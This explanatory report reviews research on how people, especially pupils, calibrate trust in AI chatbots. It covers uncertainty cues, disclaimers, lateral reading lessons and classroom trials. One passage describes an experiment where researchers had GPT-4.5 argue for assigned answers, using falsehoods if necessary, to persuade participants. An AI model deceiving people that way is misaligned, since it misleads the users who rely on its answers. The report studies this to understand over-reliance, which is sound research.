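The chatbot also expressed uncertainty every time, whether it was right or wrong, so learners could not use its wording to judge which answers to doubt. They could reduce their errors only by relying on the chatbot less. Li and colleagues found mixed effects on learning, as we would expect if some learners had started to ignore good answers along with bad ones. They conclude that designers need to make uncertainty signals more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop using the chatbot.

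An earlier experiment led by Kim, which used medical questions, suggests that how an AI words its uncertainty matters. First-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

Uncertainty cues should work better when they appear only on doubtful answers, as the coloured figures did in Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment. But a pupil who has learned to rely on such warnings might check even less when a chatbot gives a wrong answer without one.

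### Standing disclaimers

A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears under every answer, so, like a chatbot that always sounds unsure, it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. It can still help someone who didn't know that chatbots make mistakes.

Reminders may have more effect inside a chatbot's answer than at the bottom of the screen. In a university computer science class, 199 students could use a chatbot tutor to work on problems, and some of them saw added reminders such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The reminders seem to have reduced reliance on the tutor's wrong advice. They would improve calibration only if students remained about as willing to follow its right advice, which seems difficult to achieve when the reminder is the same in both cases.

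General information about AI's limits had no detectable effect, on average, on trust or willingness to share in Li and Aral's experiment. One group first read a text adapted from Google's description of AI search. The text said that the system drew on high-quality web results and reduced the risk of made-up information, then listed limitations such as misrepresenting facts. It raised both trust and willingness to share among people who had never used generative AI. A company's account of its product's weaknesses can evidently increase trust, at least when the strengths come first.

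### Answering first, or pausing

Links, highlights and disclaimers depend on the user acting on them. Jaidka and Cai argue that they so often fail because the people who most need to check an answer are the least likely to do so. They recommend building the check into the conversation, for example with a cooling-off period before the user acts on an answer or with prompts that guide the user through evaluating it. They present these proposals as predictions for other researchers to test.

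Many experiments ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, to measure how much the advice changes their minds. To find out whether answering first also protects people from wrong advice, researchers would have to compare those who do with people who see the advice straight away.

Writing down an answer before seeing the chatbot's probably helps some pupils more than others. A pupil who has written that a treaty dates from 1648 will at least notice if the chatbot gives 1658, and may look it up. A pupil who guessed has no reason to prefer the guess to the chatbot's date. The compulsory pause also takes time on every question, including the large majority that a good chatbot gets right.

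### Help that leaves people worse off alone

A cue or a chatbot can improve people's judgement while they use it without making them better at judging for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, presented at a conference in 2026. They followed 67 adults in the US and UK for four weeks. Participants were aged 20 to 63, with an average age of 40.

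Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they did the following:

1. They judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Two were fake.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which searched the web and tried to talk them out of any mistakes. Then they judged the items again.
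3. They judged new items without help.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But in the third step, when participants were on their own again, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake news, which participants became more likely to believe. Their accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed, so they had become worse at telling the two apart.

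The 15-point fall is the difference between two sets of judgements that people made just after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a comparison with their performance before the study started. The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting skill, and those fell by only 6.8 points, which could have been chance (p = .127). So the study is good evidence that a month of practice with the chatbot didn't teach people to spot fake news, but only weak evidence that it damaged the skill they already had.

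The fall may have been steeper after using the chatbot because participants had got used to leaving the work to it and found it hard to go back to doing it themselves. They may also have been tired or bored by the end of a third 40-minute session, or the last set of fakes may have been harder to spot. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so they can't separate these explanations.

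The study also doesn't show that people trusted the chatbot too much. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the six news items that the chatbot got wrong, so it was very reliable on the rest. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it after 81% of the conversations, and when it was right, they kept it after 99%. That is close to ideal, although people can respond this well to a reliable adviser and still judge poorly without it. The study also didn't test how participants would respond to a chatbot that made mistakes.

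### AI that tells and AI that asks

In the MIT News article, Danry, one of the study's researchers, says AI that "tells" people the answer is more likely to make them reliant, while AI that "asks" questions does more to help them learn to judge for themselves. He adds that asking is slower and takes more effort.

The idea is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, because the researchers didn't assign some people to a chatbot that gave answers and others to one that asked questions. They used AI to sort the conversations by 21 strategies and checked which strategies correlated with better detection of fake news. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−.18, which could have been chance) and higher accuracy afterwards (.29, p = .047). With 21 strategies compared, chance could easily produce one result like the second.

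A bigger problem is that guiding questions were even more strongly associated with accuracy at the start of the sessions, before that day's conversation (.46). Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people had learned from the questions in earlier weeks. But people who were already good at spotting fakes may have tended to have conversations with guiding questions, in which case the questions might have taught them nothing.

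Not every kind of question looked helpful. People whose chatbot asked how confident they were did worse afterwards without the chatbot (−.42, p = .003). If the question caused this, a chatbot that keeps asking "Are you sure?" might make people doubt their own judgement more than the chatbot's.

The best experimental support for having chatbots ask questions comes from Bastani and colleagues' trial with high school students in Turkey. It compared a chatbot that gave hints with an ordinary one, and found that the one that gave hints avoided the harm the ordinary one did to learning. But the trial measured maths performance rather than trust, and students who get used to hints may still accept a false one.

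### What under-18s are given

Google has given teenagers a version of the coloured highlighting that Li and Aral tested on adults. Its chatbot, Gemini, can compare an answer with web search results and colour the statements accordingly. When Google opened the chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in November 2023, it said this check would run automatically the first time a teenager asked a factual question. Running the check automatically helps because people rarely ask for one, but running it only once mainly shows teenagers how it works and does little to protect them from later errors.

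OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 that asks learners questions instead of just giving them the answer. This is closer to the "asking" that Danry recommends than to an accuracy warning, but pupils who are short of time have an obvious reason not to use it.

The best-known legal requirement is a Californian law, in force since January 2026, under which companies that run companion chatbots must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI. During long conversations, the companies must also remind these users at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't require a warning that an answer may be wrong. A pupil who knows that ChatGPT is a machine can still copy down a wrong date from it, perhaps because she thinks machines are good at dates.

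No published experiment seems to have measured whether any of these features changes how often minors accept right and wrong answers. The tool that Ozturk and colleagues built for children would have suited such an experiment, because the full version, which the older groups used, had a bar showing the model's confidence and a button that sent the answer to a second model for checking. But the researchers were studying how children design chatbots and didn't set out to test whether the bar or the button affected what children believed.

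The evidence closest to teenagers in age comes from the 18- to 24-year-olds in Li and Aral's experiment, who made up 13% of the sample. The effects of most cues showed no clear pattern by age, but low ratings from other users seemed to reduce trust more among younger adults. If this pattern holds below 18, teenagers may be especially sensitive to other users' ratings, the only cue in the experiment unrelated to accuracy.

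Links worked best in the adult experiments, but they may help younger pupils less. A link helps readers spot a wrong answer only if they open it and can tell that the page is more reliable than the chatbot, which would be hard for the younger adolescents in Brown and Gummerum's experiment. For pupils like them, highlighting the doubtful sentence might be more useful than providing three links, if the highlight is usually right.

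## Which kinds of teaching improve trust calibration

Teaching could help pupils judge the pages a chatbot links to, provided it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious of both. Lateral reading is the method with the most support from school trials, though researchers developed it for websites, not chatbots.

### Lateral reading on one website

Suppose a pupil who is researching climate change finds a site like the one in the Stanford study, which had a .org address and a group funded by fossil fuel companies behind it. If she reads laterally, she does the following:

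1. She notes the name of the group that runs the site and stops reading.
2. She opens a new browser tab and searches for the group's name, perhaps adding the word "funding".
3. She looks over the titles and site names of several results before clicking any of them. Teachers call this click restraint, and it should stop her from opening the top result out of habit.
4. She opens a page that the group doesn't control, such as a news report or a Wikipedia article, finds out who pays for the group, and looks for a second page that agrees.
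5. She goes back to her original question and looks for a source with less of a stake in the answer.

She can do this without knowing any climate science, because she is relying on what other people have written about the group, which the group can't easily change. The same kind of search can raise her trust, for instance by showing that a plain-looking page belongs to a respected research institute. In principle, lateral reading can therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

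### What the school trials found

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested the method in high school government classes in an urban US school district. They trained the teachers, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The researchers used a matched control group instead of assigning pupils at random.

Wineburg wrote in Education Week (2023) that pupils who had the lessons nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with pupils in regular classes. In *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025) put the effect at 0.34 standard deviations, which would place the average pupil who had the lessons above about 63% of those who hadn't. These descriptions can both be true, because a very low score can double and still be low, and most American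 high school students had scored close to zero on the Stanford group's tasks.

Wineburg also described a Canadian study in which students used techniques such as lateral reading six times as often after seven hours of teaching. That is a large increase, but it could mean a rise from 2% of students to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and it doesn't measure how often the students reached the right conclusion.

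Martini and colleagues' own trial had a less encouraging result. In the first half of 2023, they randomly assigned school classes in northern Italy to a control group or one of three videos, each about 20 minutes long. The first video demonstrated lateral reading and click restraint using a report about polar bears. The second used a method called inoculation to warn students about common misinformation tricks, and the third explained mental biases. The 2,288 students, whose average age was 16, then judged three Instagram posts about science on their phones.

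None of the videos detectably improved accuracy. The lateral reading video led more students to say they had read laterally, and the students who said so were more accurate, but there were too few of them to raise the group's average. They may also have been more careful to begin with.

Students in the control group accepted 23% of the false posts and only 32% of the true ones, a discernment of 9 points. Their main error was rejecting accurate science, which warnings can't fix. The inoculation video made students even more suspicious. They judged false posts better and true ones worse by almost the same amount, much as students did after Leo's lesson.

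The researchers tested the students again one to four weeks later and found no lasting effects. By then the control group had also seen a video, so the researchers had to use its earlier scores for comparison.

The Italian students watched someone else read laterally for 20 minutes, while the American pupils had six hours of lessons. That difference could easily explain the results, though the two trials also used different tests. Class size may also matter. Among students who saw the lateral reading video, those in groups of fewer than 25 averaged 4.07 for accuracy on a 1-to-6 scale, compared with 3.80 in larger groups.

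### Checking a chatbot's answer

Lateral reading begins with asking who is behind a page. This doesn't help much with a chatbot's answer, because a pupil who knows that OpenAI makes ChatGPT still can't tell whether a date in the answer is right, and has to check the claim itself.

In Wineburg and Ziv's example, a chatbot gave the number of British soldiers killed at the Battle of Lexington as two or three. If the chatbot gives no source, the pupil can search the web for British deaths at Lexington. She should leave the chatbot's number out of the search so that she doesn't just find pages that repeat it. She can then compare two pages that cite their sources. If Google puts an AI summary above the results, she still needs to open a page, because the summary may also be wrong.

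If the chatbot does give a source, she has three things to check:

- whether the page exists
- whether it says what the chatbot claims it says
- whether it is reliable, which is where ordinary lateral reading comes in

A pupil who checks only that a cited page exists will miss cases where the page says something different from the chatbot. Even if the pupil also checks that the page supports the chatbot's answer, the answer can still be wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' study, for example, a Wikipedia page supported the chatbot's wrong answer about plants.

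Brookings' *Understanding accuracy and credibility of information* (2026) advises parents to notice when a chatbot can't provide a real source they can find. This is good advice about references, since an essay shouldn't cite a book that doesn't exist. But a chatbot can state a correct fact without a source, so a missing source is a reason to check the answer rather than reject it.

Teachers can already get lessons like these. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson that applies lateral reading to AI answers. In *AI Chatbot Claims*, from the Digital Inquiry Group (formerly the Stanford History Education Group), pupils investigate a chatbot's claims. The trials with websites are a reason to expect such lessons to help, but those trials didn't test whether pupils could check an answer that has no author.

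In June 2025, Li, Liu and colleagues studied a two-and-a-half-hour lesson on chatbots for *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*. The lesson was part of a US summer course for high school students, 19 of whom took part in the study. It explained why chatbots lack recent information and invent references, how web search helps but doesn't prevent every error, and how to check answers elsewhere.

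Before and after the lesson, the students answered questions about current events, such as whether Beyoncé had brought her latest tour to Chicago, and found ten links to support one side of a debate. The researchers recorded what they did on screen.

After the lesson, students were much more careful with current events, but they hardly changed how they looked for references. One possible reason is that references take more effort to check. A student with a question about the news can switch to a tool that searches the web, while checking ten references means opening ten pages. All the students had said before the lesson that they knew chatbots could be inaccurate, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the difference. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from doing a similar task twice.

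### Telling students that chatbots make mistakes

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a lesson given as a short text. The trial took place in October 2024 with 36 Estonian students aged 18 to 19 in their last year of school.

Nineteen students read a text that explained how ChatGPT predicts words, what its limits are and how to use it well, and that included screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. On average, the full text took 4.3 minutes to read and the introduction took 0.9.

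All the students then saw eight maths puzzles from a competition for grades 7 and 8, each with an answer from GPT-4o. Four of the answers were wrong but looked convincing at first. For each puzzle, students could use ChatGPT's answer or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

| | With the full text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
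| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Discernment | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

Discernment was therefore 63.2 − 48.7 = 14.5 points with the text and 80.9 − 55.9 = 25.0 points without it. The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the fall in over-reliance wasn't (p = .236).

The text seems to have made students more suspicious in general, since they accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. Puppart and Aru doubt this because general suspicion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and with so few students, the true fall could have been as large as the 18-point drop in acceptance of right answers.

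Thinking for longer didn't clearly help either. Students who took longer to decide about wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from quick thinking. But students who took longer over right answers tended to reject more of them.

Some students may have rejected answers they didn't distrust, because that was the only way to try a puzzle themselves. A text about using ChatGPT wisely might have encouraged them to try. After a student rejected an answer, the researchers removed it from the options, so a student who had rejected a correct answer couldn't choose it after solving the puzzle.

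The trial is too small to show that the text made discernment worse. Judging by how much students' scores varied, the margin of error on the 10.5-point difference is roughly 20 points either way, so the text could have had no effect or even helped. The researchers also excluded five people for reading the text in under 30 seconds, which may have made the groups less comparable.

Whether the text helps also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and ChatGPT was wrong half the time. If students behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, those who had read the text would make about 62 correct decisions in 100, compared with 77 for those who hadn't. At the rates in the table, the text would help only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 71% of the time. But students who saw fewer errors might become less suspicious.

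Chatbots now do fairly well on some subjects where pupils might expect them to do badly. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, all of them said the question was based on a false claim. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". A pupil who had learned to distrust every chatbot would have rejected these corrections.

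Puppart and Aru cite a study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on advice. However, the participants were university students, and the advice didn't come from a chatbot like ChatGPT.

### Showing people the right answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether people are told that a chatbot makes mistakes or shown which of its answers were wrong. The participants in the first three experiments were US undergraduates, with an average age of about 21, and those in the fourth were US adults, with an average age of 37.

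Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, though some people in the third got a one-line hint instead. The researchers told GPT-4.5 which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others, and in the first two experiments it was right half the time for another group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

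The table shows how many people ended the fifth conversation agreeing with the assistant.

| | It had always been right | It had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, true answers shown | 95% | 61% |
| Second experiment, true answers not shown | 90% | 89% |
| Third experiment, true answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Third experiment, true answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

(The last question was one that participants felt unsure about in the first two experiments, and one they had answered correctly and confidently in the third.)

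When participants didn't have the true answers, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them about as much as one that had been right four times. The instructions had warned them that the assistant might not always be correct, so a general warning wasn't enough to calibrate their trust.

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer. A good record raised this only slightly, to 90%. In the first experiment, agreement with the consistently wrong assistant fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth as people saw the true answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes.

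Seeing the true answers taught people how much to trust the assistant overall, but not which of its answers to doubt. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the assistant argued for a right answer with about half the participants and a wrong answer with the rest. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seeing a good record may even make people more likely to accept a rare mistake. In the third experiment, 67% of those who had seen the assistant be right four times gave up a correct answer on its advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant but never saw the true answers. An ordinary chatbot is much more like the assistant that was usually right than the one that was always wrong. Having pupils mark a chatbot's work could therefore lead them to trust it the right amount on average without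 making them better at catching its next error.

People who began with the right answer were harder to mislead if they were confident about it, but how expert they said they were in the subject made no reliable difference. The results may exaggerate how easily people give in, because the assistants were instructed to be as persuasive as possible, using falsehoods if necessary, and participants earned nothing for being right.

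Some lessons for schoolchildren also use real errors. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a researcher showed Greek pupils false answers that ChatGPT-5 had given to factual questions. The pupils then asked it the same questions, and finally looked for errors on a topic they chose themselves. This last task is most like real use, because nobody has told the pupils that there is an error to find.

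The earlier tasks, though, used questions that ChatGPT-5 was known to get wrong, and a pupil who sees mostly failures may think they are typical. Wineburg and Ziv describe research at Purdue University in which people learned how badly AI recognised the faces of brown and Black people, and then became more sceptical of its other responses. Wineburg and Ziv present this as a success, but poor face recognition is weak evidence about whether a chatbot can explain photosynthesis, so some of the added scepticism may have been misplaced.

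### Having pupils test a chatbot

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that teaching can improve pupils' judgement rather than just make them more suspicious. Among pupils aged 13 to 15, the French study compared 76 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't.

In the workshop, pupils learned how chatbots work and discussed common faults in chatbots' answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, and tried it. They judged the result and, if needed, changed the prompt or asked another question. Two days later, all the pupils worked with a chatbot and a suggested prompt, either good or too vague, on science problems like those in Abdelghani and colleagues' earlier study.

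| | With the workshop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for their own written answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The gap between the first two rows is 23 points for pupils who attended the workshop and 12.5 points for the others, but the difference between these gaps wasn't statistically significant (p = .228). Pupils who attended may just have become warier of every suggestion, rather than better at judging which ones to trust.

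The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are stronger evidence. Those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to good prompts and answers to vague ones (p = .012). If the workshop had only made them more suspicious in general, they would have thought less of both.

The two groups may have differed before the workshop, because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The test came only two days after the workshop and was mostly about incomplete answers. The researchers didn't teach pupils to check facts against other sources, so the study can't show whether the workshop would help with a false date.

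Practice has the better record so far, and the contrast between the American lateral reading lessons and the Italian video also favors it. But the French and Estonian results don't establish that practice works better than explanation. The French pupils had two hours of teaching, which included explanations, while the Estonian students had about four minutes, and their ages and tasks were different. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to give one group an explanation, show another group errors and let a third test a chatbot, all for the same length of time.

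Building an AI system could be another form of practice, though the evidence for it is less relevant to calibration. The young people who built chatbots in Ozturk and colleagues' study mainly revealed what they thought a trustworthy chatbot should be like. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model being trained scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4), but the groups didn't differ detectably on the items about recognising AI persuasion and influence.

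### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

Many lessons are judged by what students say afterwards, which can be misleading. In the French study, pupils who attended the workshop behaved differently but hardly changed their questionnaire answers about AI, and those answers were unrelated to how well pupils did on the science problems (r = .01). By contrast, about a quarter of the participants in Rani and colleagues' four-week study felt they were getting better at spotting fake news even as their performance declined, MIT News reports.

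O'Brien, Ellis and colleagues (2026) measured only opinions in *Skepticism vs. Convenience*. They surveyed physics students at Virginia Tech, nearly all in their first year, before and after two 75-minute classes on AI.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Help from AI can leave me with false confidence in my understanding | 58% | 88% |
| AI is better at solving problems than the average physics student | 54% | 32% |
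| AI can solve introductory physics problems with high accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| If I used AI, it would probably be because of deadlines | 65% | 88% |

The classes gave students good reason to worry about false confidence. Students used AI to learn how to solve a problem about the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch when its source or the listener moves. Nearly all got it right, and most rated their understanding at 7 or more out of 10. They then tried a similar problem without AI, and most got it wrong, many confidently. The exercise had no comparison group that learned the method from a teacher or textbook, so it can't show that AI was the cause.

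Other opinions changed for weaker reasons. Far fewer students afterwards thought AI was better than the average student, even though the instructors had pointed out that it is very accurate at introductory physics. One wrote, "I don't trust AI as much at all anymore", after learning that chatbots are "probability machines". But students can't infer how often a chatbot is right from the fact that it works with probabilities.

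Some of the shift may also have come from a change in who answered, since 53 students took the first survey and only 42 took the second. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each student's answers across the two. The study also had no control group.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether students checked more answers or relied less on AI after the classes. The share of students who said they used AI to get solutions more often than was good for their learning rose from 53% to 75%, but they may have been using it as much as before and only lowered their idea of how much they should use it.
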